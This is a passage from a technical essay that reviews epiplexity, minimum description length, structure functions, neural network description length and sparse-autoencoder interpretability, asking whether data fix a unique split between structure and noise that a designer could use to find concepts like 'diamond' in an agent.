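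However, the difference between the two orders arises because these networks have to predict tokens in the order in which they receive them, and it is probably not a difference in epiplexity as defined. A program could swap the two halves of a record back before computing the record's probability, which would add almost nothing to the program's length or running time. A simple and quickly reversible change of format therefore barely affects the total code length under the formal definition, or the classical structure function, but it does change the estimates.

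Finzi and colleagues compared 5 billion tokens each of web text, chess games and small greyscale images, with a budget of 6 × 10^18 arithmetic operations. Text had the most epiplexity, followed by chess and then images. More than 99% of the information in the images was random. They derived a formula for larger datasets from published scaling laws, which describe how loss falls as networks and datasets grow. With their fitted constants, the formula gives about 90 billion bits of structure in a trillion tokens of text and about 5 billion in a trillion tokens of 32 by 32 pixel images, for ever larger networks. These are prequential figures, so they may be several times too high. A token of text is also a different unit from a pixel value, and representing the images with learned codes instead of pixels raised their epiplexity considerably.

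Finzi and colleagues think the greater structure in text helps to explain why training on text transfers so widely to other tasks. They also re-examined language models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 125 billion tokens. A method that favours data on which the loss is falling quickly had given better results on other tasks than ordinary sampling, and it also gave higher epiplexity. The higher estimate is largely to be expected, because favouring such data comes close to maximising the area under the loss curve directly. Finzi and colleagues stress that epiplexity measures the amount of structure, whether or not that structure is relevant to a given task.

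Later work supports that caution. In *Compositional Objectives*, Vivekananda, Bettadapura and Subramanian (2026) studied a quick substitute for epiplexity that Zhang and Levin had proposed as a training goal for image networks. They proved that two representations can have the same score even if one allows perfect classification and the other allows only guessing. In their ImageNet experiments, the network with the most predictable representation reached 3.3% accuracy, while a network with a less predictable one reached 7.0%, though training was short and accuracy was low for all networks. The proof concerns the substitute, but epiplexity has a similar limitation because it measures a program's length, which can't show what the program is about.

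*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) adds a second version of epiplexity that does depend on content. It is the information that an agent's internal state carries about a variable describing the hidden structure of its environment. This ties the measure to the world, but the benchmark's designer has to supply the variable. For ontology identification, the designer would already need to know how to describe what they are looking for.

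### Agents with different computing power

Conway's Game of Life is a cellular automaton on a two-dimensional grid. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. Small patterns called gliders move one cell diagonally every four steps.

Suppose two agents have to predict what random boards of a million cells will look like after 1,000 steps. Updating every cell at every step takes a billion operations. An agent that can perform ten billion operations per board runs the rule. Its model is perhaps a few hundred bits long and makes no errors. An agent limited to a hundred million operations per board can't run the rule to the end, even if it knows the rule. It does better with a catalogue of gliders and other patterns, their speeds and the results of their collisions. This catalogue makes its program longer, and some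 of the outcome remains unpredictable.

If the slower agent gains enough computing power, its best model changes from the catalogue to the rule, an ontology shift that requires no discovery about the world. Gliders still appear on the boards that the new model computes, but nothing in the program refers to them. A designer who had attached a value to the catalogue's entry for gliders would have to write a new test that finds gliders in the computed boards.

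Finzi and colleagues observed what looks like such a shift with rule 54. Some networks had to predict the state after 64 steps directly, while others could write out an intermediate state every four steps. At first, the direct networks gave shorter total codes, and their epiplexity rose with the computing budget. Beyond a certain budget, the step-by-step networks gave shorter total codes, and both the total code length and the epiplexity dropped abruptly. The step-by-step networks had probably learned to run the rule, though the experiment measured code lengths and did not inspect the circuits. No one has proved that the Game of Life meets Finzi and colleagues' proposed formal definition of emergence, which requires the extra structure for the slower observer to grow without limit as the board gets larger.

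Suppose that every board contains only well-separated gliders, all moving in the same direction, and that its edges wrap around. After 1,000 steps, the whole picture has moved 250 cells diagonally. A program that shifts every live cell by that amount is exact, fast and almost certainly shorter than one that runs the rule. Both agents therefore keep the same model, the law of motion for gliders, even though the faster agent could run the rule.

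Background knowledge can also move the split. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the idea to markets, observes that the epiplexity of simulated price paths can collapse once the learner has the simulator's code. But the code helps only a learner with enough time to use it, as the slower agent in the Game of Life shows.

The second premise, that the division is unique, therefore fails across agents with different time limits. How badly it fails in practice depends on whether faster agents can reach the underlying rule. Finzi and colleagues expect this to be uncommon in natural data, where more computing power should usually reveal more structure. A one-carat diamond contains about 10^22 carbon atoms, so even an agent with a complete theory of quantum fields would have to predict most facts about it in coarser terms. This is a good reason to expect some concept of diamond to survive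 many increases in computing power, but it does not guarantee it, because a longer program need not contain the shorter one it replaces.

P* isn't guaranteed to be unique at a single time limit either. Two programs of the same length can tie, and the definition doesn't choose between them. The definition also has no tolerance, so when two programs nearly tie, a change of programming language can reverse the choice between a short model and a long one, as it can with sophistication.

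The fourth premise, that a real agent can find or approximate the structural part, is more plausible with a time limit. Candidate programs that don't answer in time are rejected, so the halting problem no longer prevents the search. For a known source, an exhaustive search would find P*, although it would take exponentially long. Training finds good models much faster, and the length of the code shows how good they are relative to one another. But the structural part that requential coding produces consists of coded samples and a training procedure for retraining a network. A designer who wants to find diamond must still retrain the network and look inside it.

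## Description length in statistical practice and in neural networks

A limit on running time is one way to make the division into structure and noise computable. Another way, used by statisticians, is to fix the family of models they will consider before they see the data. Jorma Rissanen developed this idea into the minimum description length principle (MDL) in 1978, partly inspired by Kolmogorov's 1965 paper on complexity. MDL selects the model in the family that gives the shortest total description of the data.

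Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, begins with the earliest version, a two-part code of length

L(H) + L(D|H).

Here H is a hypothesis, such as a coin with a 60% chance of heads, and D is the data. The second term is usually −log P(D|H), as before. In Rissanen's version, the first term is the length of H in an agreed code for the family, rather than the length of the shortest program for H, so anyone can calculate both terms.

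When the family of models is restricted, some regular data will look like noise, as the binary digits of π almost certainly would if the family consisted of Markov chains. Grünwald considers this acceptable because no computable method finds every regularity, and people often know enough about a problem to choose a suitable family. The restriction also excludes universal machines, which would otherwise serve as the model for every string.

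### A thousand days of weather

Suppose a record of 1,000 days has a 1 for each day with rain and a 0 for each dry day. It rained on 400 days. Rain followed a dry day 120 times out of 600, and a dry day followed rain 120 times out of 400. (The day before the record began was dry, and so was the last day.)

We can compare three models. A fair coin has no adjustable parameters. A biased coin has one, the chance of rain. A first-order Markov chain has two, the chance of rain after a dry day and the chance of rain after a wet one.

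Stating the number of rainy days exactly would take log 1,001, or about 10 bits. This is more precision than needed, because encoding the record with a 41% chance of rain instead of 40% adds only about 0.3 bits. Chance alone moves the observed frequency by an amount of order 1/√n, so n observations can distinguish only about √n values of a parameter. Specifying one of them takes log √n = ½ log n bits, or about 5 bits for n = 1,000.

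| Model | Bits for parameters | Bits for the data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Biased coin | 5 | 971 | 976 |
| First-order Markov chain | 10 | 786 | 796 |

These totals omit the few bits that identify the type of model and a small constant for each type. MDL selects the Markov chain. The structure in the record is the weather's tendency to persist, specified by two rounded probabilities, and the remaining 786 bits are noise.

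Now suppose that the weather hardly persists. It again rains on 400 days, but rain follows a dry day 230 times instead of 120, close to the 240 times expected if the days were independent. The Markov chain now saves only about 1.3 bits on the data, and its extra parameter still takes 5 bits to encode, so MDL selects the biased coin and treats the slight persistence as noise. In a record 1,000 times as long with the same proportions, the chain would save about 1,250 bits and its extra parameter would take 10, so MDL would select the chain.

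The amount of data can therefore change what counts as structure and what counts as noise, even when the weather and the family of models stay the same. In a more extreme example from Grünwald, a statistician fits polynomials to noisy measurements of an exponential curve. No polynomial matches the curve exactly, and the degree that MDL selects keeps rising as measurements accumulate. Two agents that use the same method on the same world can thus find different structure because one has more data.

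The code for the hypotheses is another source of variation, because any hypothesis can have a short description in one code and a long one in another. But if a Markov chain generated the data, and the code for hypotheses does not change with the sample size, then with probability one, two-part MDL will select that chain for every large enough sample. How large the sample has to be depends on the code.

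### One-part codes

Later versions of MDL remove the arbitrary code for hypotheses by giving the whole family a single code. For two tosses of a coin, this code starts with the probability of each outcome under whichever coin fits it best. Two heads have probability 1 under a coin that always lands heads, and two tails have probability 1 under a coin that always lands tails. Heads then tails and tails then heads each have probability ¼ under a fair coin. These four numbers add up to 2.5 rather than 1, so dividing each by 2.5 turns them into a probability distribution, with values 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1.

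The resulting code spends log 2.5, or about 1.3 bits, more on every outcome than the coin that fits that outcome best. No other code has a smaller worst case. In general the extra cost is

COMP(M) = log Σ P(x | best hypothesis in M for x),

where M is the family and the sum covers all possible data x of the given length. For 1,000 tosses of a biased coin the sum is about 40, so the extra cost is 5.3 bits, close to the 5 bits of the two-part code. Grünwald interprets the sum as roughly the number of hypotheses in the family that the data could tell apart.

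COMP also measures differences in complexity between models with the same number of parameters. In psychophysics, Stevens's law and Fechner's law both relate the physical intensity of a stimulus to its perceived intensity. Each has two parameters, but Stevens's law uses a power function and Fechner's uses a logarithm. Myung, Balasubramanian and Pitt generated many samples of four points from Fechner's law and fitted both laws to each sample. Stevens's law still fitted better in 67% of the trials. It can fit more patterns, so its COMP is larger, and MDL selects Fechner's law when the two fit equally well.

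For our purposes, the improvement has a drawback, because the message no longer separates the parameters from the noise. We can use a one-part code to compare families and find, for example, that Markov chains describe the weather better than coins do, but no part of the message encodes the chance of rain after a dry day. A statistician who wants the parameters must estimate them in a further step. Grünwald describes three ways to do this, which agree for large samples but can differ considerably for small ones.

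Rissanen treated a family of models as a language for describing useful properties of data, and he did not think of the selected model as the truth about the source. He treated noise as whatever remains to be encoded once someone has chosen the language. On this view, calling data noisy means only that the current models do not compress them, and another family might compress them very well. This position is modest and defensible for a statistician, but it gives little support to the hope that the data alone determine what counts as structure.

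### Shorter codes that fit worse

Counting finds the best Markov chain of a given order, but richer model families require a search that keeps the model with the shortest two-part code found so far. If the family is as broad as Kolmogorov's, nobody can tell when the search has reached the best model.

Adriaans and Vitányi, in *Approximation of the Two-Part MDL Code*, show that the fit can also get worse while a search shortens the total description. Their example uses finite automata, simple machines that read a string one symbol at a time and either accept or reject it. The data are 262,144 strings, half of all the 20-bit strings with an even number of 1s. The search starts with an automaton that stores the whole list. Describing it takes more than 20 million bits, but it fits perfectly because it accepts exactly the strings in the data. The search then finds a two-state automaton that checks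 only whether the number of 1s is even. This automaton fits worse because it accepts twice as many strings as there are in the data. Picking out the right half takes about 524,000 bits, but the total still falls by a factor of about 40.

How well the new model fits depends on which half the data contain. If someone chose the strings at random, evenness is the only regularity, and the fit is still essentially perfect. If the data are the first half in alphabetical order, they are exactly the strings that begin with 0. The two-state automaton misses this, so the data have a randomness deficiency of about 524,000 bits, compared with about zero for the list. The code lengths are the same in both cases, so comparing them does not reveal the difference in fit. A four-state automaton that also checks the first bit would describe the alphabetical data in a few dozen bits, but a search that stopped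 before finding it would end with a worse fit than it started with.

The earlier guarantee that a large enough saving improves the fit assumed that the old model's program was already as short as possible. Adriaans and Vitányi drop this assumption by requiring the saving to exceed, by a logarithmic margin, the number of bits by which that program could still be compressed. The stored list fails this test for the alphabetical data, because its 20 million bits compress to a few dozen. Nobody can check the condition in general, since it involves the uncomputable K. (A second example in the paper, which uses a single string, does not work as printed. It assigns a complexity of 4n/9 bits to a block only n/3 bits long.)

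Adriaans and Vitányi acknowledge considerable evidence that compression nonetheless works for learning grammars from real data, and infer that the languages or data involved must have special properties. But a designer cannot conclude from a fall in an agent's total code length that each new model captures more of the structure.

### Removing noise from pictures and prose

Grünwald and Vitányi note that for many compressors, the compressed size of most strings of interest is close to K. One can therefore replace K with a compressor and test whether the theory separates structure from noise in practice. De Rooij and Vitányi did this for three small pictures and a passage of text in *Approximating Rate-Distortion Graphs of Individual Data*.

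They looked for simplified versions y of an object x. The total code for x consists of a compressed version of y, the distance between x and y, and the position of x in a list of all objects at that distance from y. The y that gives the shortest total code serves as the minimal sufficient statistic. An exhaustive search was impossible, so they used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mutates and recombines candidates and discards the weak ones. The more complex objects took weeks on a desktop computer.

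Their clearest success was with a 64-by-64-pixel black-and-white picture of a cross, in which they had inverted 377 of the 4,096 pixels. The noisy picture compressed to 3,179 bits. The version with the smallest total compressed to 260 bits and differed from the original in only three pixels. It was also the best reconstruction the search had found, so they could identify it from the code length without access to the original. A simple method that inverts any pixel that differs from most of its neighbours left 40 errors, nearly all along the edges of the cross.

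A greyscale picture of a mouse was harder to denoise. De Rooij and Vitányi added random noise to every pixel, and the version with the smallest total description length was simpler than the best reconstruction. It had lost some structure along with the noise, and its difference from the original picture contained visible lighter and darker patches.

The same mouse picture without added noise shows how structure as the theory defines it can differ from what a viewer would call structure. The picture compressed to 7,995 bits, and the only sufficient statistic the search found was the picture itself, so almost all the bits counted as structure. Yet the picture began to look significantly worse only after more than half of this information had been removed. The difference arises because the theory's criterion does not take into account which details a viewer cares about.

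For the text, de Rooij and Vitányi took a passage from Oscar Wilde's *The Picture of Dorian Gray* and corrupted it with 68 random insertions, deletions and replacements of characters. They also gave the compressor the rest of the first two chapters. The selected version had 46 errors. It corrected 26 of the original errors, left 20 unchanged, replaced 22 with different errors, and introduced four new ones. Many of the wrong changes produced real words. For example, the noise had turned "learned" into "JeaFned", and the selected version changed this to "yearned".

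Background knowledge affected which text counted as simple. Without any other text, the compressor encoded Wilde's passage in 3,344 bits and the faulty reconstruction in 3,334, so the reconstruction looked slightly simpler. With the two chapters, it encoded Wilde's passage in 1,746 bits and the reconstruction in 1,902. A reader who knows more English, or more of Wilde's writing, would separate structure from noise differently.

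The compressor also affected the results. In theory, no two-part code can be appreciably shorter than the shortest description of the whole object. But in all three denoising experiments, the code based on the selected version was shorter than the compressed size of the noisy object. De Rooij and Vitányi attribute this to the compressor's poor handling of noise. It used 2,736 bits to encode the pattern of inverted pixels in the cross, although about 1,810 bits are enough to specify which 377 of the 4,096 pixels changed. It also compressed rectangular shapes better than round ones, so at the lowest code lengths the mouse appeared as a set of rectangles.

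### What restricting the models changes

In the experiment with the cross, each model was in effect a Hamming ball, the set of all strings that differ from some central string in at most a given number of places. Vereshchagin and Shen report results for this and other restricted families. The family must satisfy three conditions: an algorithm can list its members, it contains the set of all n-bit strings for each n, and smaller members can cover any larger one without too much overlap. Hamming balls satisfy all three, as do sets of strings that share certain fixed bits.

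Searching for the shortest two-part code within such a family still finds a model that fits nearly as well as the family allows at that complexity. The proof needs new arguments, because one can no longer cut a model into arbitrary pieces. The link between structure and running time has no obvious counterpart here, since it is unclear how a restriction on the models would enter into it.

The amount of structure, however, can change completely. Vereshchagin and Shen describe a set E of strings spread so thinly that any Hamming ball of a certain radius contains at most n of them. An exhaustive search can find such a set, so E has a short description. If the strings have a million bits and the radius is 110,000, E and each ball both have about 2^500,000 members. A random member x of E then has a complexity of about 500,000 bits.

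If any set may serve as a model, E is an excellent one because it is simple and x is a typical member. Nearly all 500,000 bits of x are then noise. Now suppose only Hamming balls are allowed, and consider one of radius 110,000 that contains x. Given that ball, we can list the members of E inside it and identify x by its position in the list, which is at most n. The ball must therefore be about as complex as x, and its two-part code takes about a million bits, twice the length of the shortest program. The only sufficient ball is essentially x alone, so all 500,000 bits count as structure.

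Both cases use the same string x and the same criterion for choosing a model. Fixing a model family makes the split between structure and noise computable and avoids the degenerate models of the unrestricted theory, but the choice of family also determines much of the answer.

### The description length of a neural network

Many large neural networks can be compressed heavily, so counting the bits in their weights overstates their description length. Estimates of epiplexity instead count the bits needed to repeat the training. Another option is to find a shorter code for the weights.

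Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, looked for a code that would not favour some regularities arbitrarily. For a network trained on labelled inputs, the total description length is the number of bits needed to encode the weights plus the number needed to encode the labels given the network's predictions. A prior, which assigns a probability to each setting of the weights, determines how many bits the weights need. A bad prior could give a simple rule a long description, and training to minimise the total would then miss that rule.

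They proved that transformers have codes without this defect, in the following sense. As the number of layers and the context length grow, the shortest total description approaches the best that any two-part code of this kind can achieve, up to a constant that does not depend on the data. The proof builds a transformer that simulates a universal Turing machine. Extra tokens placed before the input hold the program, and the layers carry out its steps. Under the prior, each bit of the program adds one bit to the description length.

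If the program were stored in the network's internal layers instead of the extra tokens, the best bound that Shaw and colleagues obtained with standard compression methods would grow with the square of the program's length. The theorem concerns the length of the best code and does not imply that only one network achieves that length.

A network that simulates a Turing machine would be very inefficient, so Shaw and colleagues also devised a version of the objective that ordinary training methods can try to minimise. This version favours weights that cluster around a few shared values, because they have shorter descriptions, and it counts fewer bits for weights whose exact values do not matter. They proved that it has the same kind of guarantee.

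Shaw and colleagues tested it on parity, the task of deciding whether a string contains an odd or even number of 1s. Transformers usually learn parity on string lengths seen in training but fail on longer strings. To find out whether any failure came from the objective or from the search, they also used a compiler to construct a transformer that computes parity by a simple rule, and started one training run from those weights.

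| Starting weights | Objective | Bits for the weights | Accuracy in training | Accuracy on longer strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Prediction only | not measured | 100% | 56.4% |
| Random | Description length | 2,800,000 | 100% | 60.4% |
| Constructed by hand | Description length | 870 | 100% | 100% |

The network with the right rule scored much better on the objective, with a description more than 3,000 times shorter. But standard training methods, starting from random weights, did not find it, and the network they found was only slightly better on longer strings than one trained without regard to description length. In a smaller experiment, the clusters of weight values had merged into one instead of staying separate and narrow, which suggests one reason for the failure. For a designer, this is a discouraging result on a very easy problem.

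### Dictionaries of features

Other researchers leave the trained network as it is and look for a short description of what happens inside it. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions, called features. It expresses each internal state of the first network as a sum of a few features. Many features have a recognisable meaning, such as a place or a grammatical role. If the dictionary listed the network's concepts, a designer could find the concept of diamond in it.

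Choosing a dictionary's size by sparsity alone favours enormous dictionaries. In the extreme case, the dictionary has one entry for each state, which amounts to memorising the data. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, proposed choosing the dictionary by description length instead. A larger dictionary needs fewer features for each state, but naming each feature takes more bits. When they tried this on images of handwritten digits, features that represented substantial line segments gave the shortest descriptions. Dictionaries of whole memorised digits and dictionaries of tiny fragments both gave longer ones.

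As a rough example of how such a criterion would treat concepts, suppose a dictionary has 16,384 entries, so that naming one takes 14 bits. When a network reads about Einstein, its state might be the sum of three features, for scientist, Germany and fame. Naming all three takes about 39 bits rather than 42, because their order does not matter. A separate entry for Einstein would save about 25 bits each time he comes up, but storing it would take about 6,100 bits if an entry consists of 768 numbers of 8 bits each. The new entry would therefore shorten the total description only after Einstein had come up about 240 times. Description length gives a definite answer to whether Einstein is one concept or three, but the answer depends on how often the data mention him, and the same would hold for diamond.

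The example of Einstein comes from *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, in which Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether these dictionaries contain a complete list of indivisible features. To test completeness, they moved features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. Some improved the smaller dictionary's reconstructions, so it had been missing information. To test indivisibility, they trained another sparse autoencoder on a dictionary's entries. Many entries were combinations of more general ones, including the entry for Einstein, which split into the three parts above. They found no dictionary size that was clearly the right one.

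Paulo and Belrose (2025) found a more direct problem in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained sparse autoencoders on the same network and data, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights. For dictionaries of about 131,000 features, trained on one layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared between seeds. They saw the same effect in several layers of three language models, with two datasets and several autoencoder designs. An older design that penalises the total strength of the active features was more stable across seeds than a newer one that keeps a fixed number of the strongest. They concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to break up a network's states but should not be taken for a list of the features the network uses.

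The seeds may disagree because many different dictionaries describe the network about equally well, so the best description is not unique. Alternatively, one dictionary may be clearly better than the rest, and training may fail to find it, as it failed to find the short solution for parity. Distinguishing these explanations requires comparing not only features but also total description lengths, including the bits needed to specify each dictionary. All the dictionaries were trained on the same network, so the disagreement concerns the tool and does not show that separately trained networks have different concepts.

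Parameter decomposition applies the idea to a network's weights. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, split the weights into components that add up to the original weights. They looked for a short description of how the network works, in which each component is simple and only a few are needed for any one input. In small artificial networks whose mechanisms were already known, the method recovered those mechanisms, including one spread over several layers. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced a version that is less sensitive to its settings and can handle somewhat larger networks. Testing against a known answer is an advantage over sparse autoencoders, for which nobody has a list of the true features. But recovering a mechanism that someone built into a toy network is much easier than finding one concept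 in a model of the world.

Practice supports the second premise, that the division is unique, only in a conditional form. Agents that share a family of models, a code, background knowledge and a large enough sample can be expected to agree on a clear regularity such as the persistence of the weather. A designer can fix these conditions for a method of analysis, but cannot assume that an agent's own learning met them. The fourth premise, that a real agent can approximate the structural part, holds for problems as simple as the cross. The evidence for networks is weaker so far, because a measure that ranks the right solution first is of little use if the search never reaches that solution.

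## Several levels of structure in one object

A structure function can drop steeply more than once. Suppose a string of a million bits has complexity 400,000. Its curve starts at 1,000,000 and falls by one bit for each bit of α, except at two points. At α = 100,000 it drops from 900,000 to 600,000, and at α = 200,000 it drops from 500,000 to 200,000 and reaches the sufficiency line. Such a string exists because every curve that satisfies the basic constraints is the structure function of some string. The minimal sufficient statistic has a complexity of 200,000. A model half as complex captures one layer of regularity and leaves another in the noise, but it already shortens the two-part code from 1,000,000 bits to 700,000.

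Vereshchagin and Vitányi call a complexity critical if the two-part code gets shorter there. At other complexities, a model can fit perfectly and still contain unrelated information, as the earlier set of two independent random strings does. This can't happen at a critical complexity, because any model that fits about as well as possible is also about as small as possible.

Their example of a picture suggests what the layers might be. Divide the picture into patches of equal length, and let the number of ones in each patch stand for its colour, such as cobalt blue. The sequence of colours is the image. A patch may be a typical cobalt blue, or the ones in it may form some pattern of their own. Several models now summarise the same picture:

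- A model of both the image and the patterns within patches captures the total picture.
- A model of the image alone is sufficient only if every patch is a typical example of its colour.
- A model of the colours alone is sufficient only if their arrangement is random, which is surely false of real images.
- A model of one patch is sufficient only if its colour is simple to specify and everything else in the picture is typical.

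If the image is simple and the patterns within patches are more complicated, the curve can drop once when α is large enough to describe the image and again when it is large enough to describe the patterns too.

### Emergence as several drops

Emergence usually means that a large system has properties its parts lack, as living things do compared with their molecules. Whether a property counts as new is then a matter of judgement. In *An Algorithmic Approach to Emergence*, Bédard and Bergeron (2022) proposed a definition meant to remove that judgement, under which data display emergence if their structure function has several drops.

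To locate the drops, they start with the simplest model of x. As α grows, they use the extra bits to specify the position of x in that model, and each bit halves the model. When the structure function falls below the value this gives by more than a threshold of order log n, they switch to the best model of that complexity and continue from there. They call the models adopted this way minimal partial models. The last one is the minimal sufficient statistic.

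The string x, together with a few extra bits, determines each of these models. Given a model's complexity and size, one can run all programs whose length equals that complexity until one of them prints a small enough set that contains x. The height of each drop equals the reduction in randomness deficiency from one model to the next. In the example above, the deficiency is 600,000 bits for the set of all million-bit strings, 300,000 for the first partial model and zero for the second.

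Bédard and Bergeron also show how the models relate to one another. If S_i is one of them and S_j is a later one, then to logarithmic precision

K(S_i|S_j) ≤ α_i − α_(i−1),

where α_i is the complexity of S_i. They conclude that complex models almost completely specify the simpler ones. The general bound is weaker than that. In the example, it allows up to 100,000 bits for computing the first partial model from the second, which is the first model's entire complexity. A separate lemma covers drops that happen within a single bit of α, and there the cost is only of order log n.

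The number of levels is less objective when the curve has no sharp drops. On Vereshchagin's gradual curve, with k = 1,000,000 and d = 1,000, the two-part code gets one bit shorter for every 1,000 bits of α. With a threshold of 50 bits, the procedure would adopt a new model about every 50,000 bits and find about 20 levels. With a threshold of 100 bits, it would find about 10.

The proof of the theorem that later models contain earlier ones relies on the halting information in the models, so the theorem is not evidence that a model of biology contains a model of chemistry. Vereshchagin and Shen regarded the halting information in the models of two old recordings as a failure of the theory. Bédard and Bergeron reply that the models should share information because the recordings share a distant origin in a very long computation. But the theorem also applies to strings with no common origin,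 so their reply does not explain it.

They acknowledge that the universe seems too young for such computations. The universe may compute more than we think, its initial conditions may have contained the information, or natural systems may have only relatively simple models. The last option agrees best with the earlier result that data from a short randomised program almost never have a large minimal model. If that option is right, the levels in ordinary data must lie close together at low complexities.

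### A gas on a grid

Bédard and Bergeron illustrate their definition with a simulated gas. Particles move up, down, left or right on a square grid, pass through one another, and reverse direction at the walls. A pseudorandom generator sets their starting positions and directions. The data x record how many particles are in each cell at each step, but not which way they are moving.

Suppose the grid is 100 by 100 cells and holds 1,000 particles, the simulation runs for 1,000 steps, and the generator has a 64-bit seed. Their encoding uses one bit for each cell and one for each particle at each step, so x has 11 million bits. The following models leave very different amounts of noise.

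| Model | Bits for the position of x |
|---|---|
| All strings of that length | 11,000,000 |
| All records with 1,000 particles at every step | about 4,800,000 |
| All records that obey the rules of motion | about 6,800 |
| All records that also start from the generator's output | 64 |

The second model, which is not in their paper, is a crude macroscopic description that specifies the density of the gas but not how its particles move. The third model contains the laws and treats the initial state as noise. The fourth also explains the initial state. Even the seed might have some structure if it were long enough, such as more frequent use of the programmer's favourite keys.

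Moving a detail from the noise into the model does not always produce a drop. If the number of steps were random, stating it would add as many bits to the model as it removed from the noise. Only a number with a shorter description, such as an exact power of ten, would produce a drop.

Bédard and Bergeron call the position of x in a model its boundary conditions. In mechanics, for example, a friction coefficient comes from outside the theory, so it is noise at that level. A more complex model of molecules could explain the coefficient, which would make it structure at the next level.

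They stress that the curve for the gas is only a conjecture, because each known model gives just an upper bound. All the models in the table are short programs, perhaps tens to hundreds of bits long, so theorems that hold only to logarithmic precision may not distinguish them. If the generator's program were longer than the time-limited universal machine U_A, that machine could take the program and seed as its input, and the generator would count as noise.

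### Temperature and molecules

The particles on the grid all move at the same speed, so the simulated gas has no temperature in the ordinary sense. For a real gas, statistical mechanics treats all microscopic states with the same values of conserved quantities, such as energy, as equally likely. Bédard and Bergeron apply this to a series of snapshots that record the microscopic state to limited precision. If the snapshots are far enough apart, they are like random draws from the states with the right energy. The set of those states is then a sufficient statistic, and the laws of motion cannot shorten the description further.

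How far apart the snapshots must be depends on how chaotic the system is, meaning how fast small errors grow. Suppose one wants N snapshots of a coordinate to k bits of precision, and an error in the initial state doubles d times between snapshots. Computing the snapshots from the initial state takes about k + dN bits, while listing them takes kN. For 1,000 snapshots at 16 bits each, the list takes 16,000 bits. The initial state takes about 4,000 bits if errors double four times between snapshots, but about 20,000 if they double 20 times, in which case the list is shorter.

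So "gas with a temperature" and "molecules that obey laws of motion" could appear as two drops, but only if the data followed individual molecules at very short intervals. A molecule in air collides several billion times a second, so the snapshots would have to be less than about a nanosecond apart. Thermometer and pressure gauge readings could support a drop for the gas law, but a model of molecules would only lengthen the description of those readings unless they were fine enough to register molecular fluctuations.

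Even with ideal data, the drops might be hard to tell apart. Describing the set of states with a given energy requires a formula for the energy, and in classical mechanics the same formula determines the motion. The two models may therefore differ in complexity by no more than a short program for computing trajectories.

### Many patterns in one data set

Gell-Mann and Lloyd defined the effective complexity of an object as the length of a highly compressed description of its regularities. To formalize this, they place the object in an ensemble of similar objects and measure the complexity of the ensemble. This measure is essentially sophistication, but it requires deciding beforehand which features are regular and which are incidental.

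In the original criticism of effective complexity, the philosopher James McAllister argues that the data do not settle that decision. The value for a data set, he says, depends on investigators' cognitive and practical interests. For a string without a physical interpretation, the value is close to zero, equal to K(x), or arbitrary, depending on the criterion used to pick out the regular part. A defender can reply that effective complexity is well defined relative to a stated context, but would then be conceding that the string alone does not determine it.

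*Is Any Pattern Nonreal?* (McAllister, 2026) develops the argument with measurements of sea level. Sea level is about 20 kilometres higher at the equator than at the poles, because the earth rotates. It is about 150 metres higher around Iceland than around Sri Lanka, because mass is unevenly distributed inside the earth. It is about 0.2 metres higher at the Pacific end of the Panama Canal than at the Atlantic end, and oceanographers attribute differences on this scale to tides, currents, wind and other local causes. The large pattern is simple and leaves a lot of noise, while the smaller ones are more complex and leave less. Each pattern has a cause, so no single noise level is correct.

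One can write any data set as the sum of any pattern of the same length and a remainder. McAllister holds that a test for real patterns must not assume in advance what the world contains or depend on a choice of ours, such as a limit of 10% noise. Prediction does not provide such a test. If a pattern fits new data worse than the old, we learn only that its noise level is higher than we thought. Compression does not provide one either. Suppose a cause A produces a pattern P, which compresses the data better than a spurious pattern Q. Changing the other causes at work could produce new data that Q compresses better, even though A still produces P. McAllister concludes that all patterns are equally real, because the world causes the whole data set and so must cause every component of it. Noise in one project can be the signal in another. For instance, astronomers studying the spectra of stars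 ignored the lines that ozone in the atmosphere had added.

Dennett (1991) takes a more moderate position in *Real Patterns*, that many patterns are real but not all. He printed six frames of 900 dots, all with the same black and white bars but with between 1% and 50% random errors. By his criterion, a pattern is real if some description of the data that uses it is shorter than a list of every dot, which here takes 900 bits. With 1% noise, describing the bars takes a few tens of bits and specifying the errors takes about 73 more. With 33% noise, the errors take about 823 bits, so the description that uses the bars is still slightly shorter than the list. With 50% noise, using the bars saves nothing, so the frame no longer contains the pattern.

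Two observers can also use different real patterns in the same data. Jones bets on the next dot by assuming plain bars and allowing for many errors. Brown has found a more complicated pattern in what Jones treats as noise, and allows for an error rate of only 5%. Both get rich, and Dennett sees no need to call either of them wrong, since Jones's cruder pattern is easier to calculate and may let him place more bets.

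### How far the drops answer the objection

Jones's and Brown's patterns could be two drops in one curve. Jones has the best model below a certain complexity, and Brown has a better one above it. Nobody has to choose a noise level, because the curve includes every level at which a more complex model shortens the total code. This answers the part of McAllister's criticism that assumes effective complexity must select one pattern.

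The curve also excludes most of the patterns that McAllister would admit. Subtracting a random string from a data set leaves a remainder about as long as the data, and the random string takes just as many bits to describe. This decomposition therefore roughly doubles the description, even if the world caused every component of the data. The example of P and Q is also less damaging than it looks. If Q greatly compresses the new data, whoever rearranged the causes has put a regularity there, and we can reasonably count it as real. The example does show that a cause can be present without shortening the best description, so the drops in the curve are not a list of causes.

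The investigator's interests still affect which levels appear, because the investigator chooses the data. Data from a global survey of sea level would have an early drop for the earth's rotation, but data from a tide gauge in one harbour would not. Bédard and Bergeron accept that a scientist's knowledge and biases affect what gets measured, but reply that the resulting string is still objective data from some real process. That is true, but the levels are still relative to the string.

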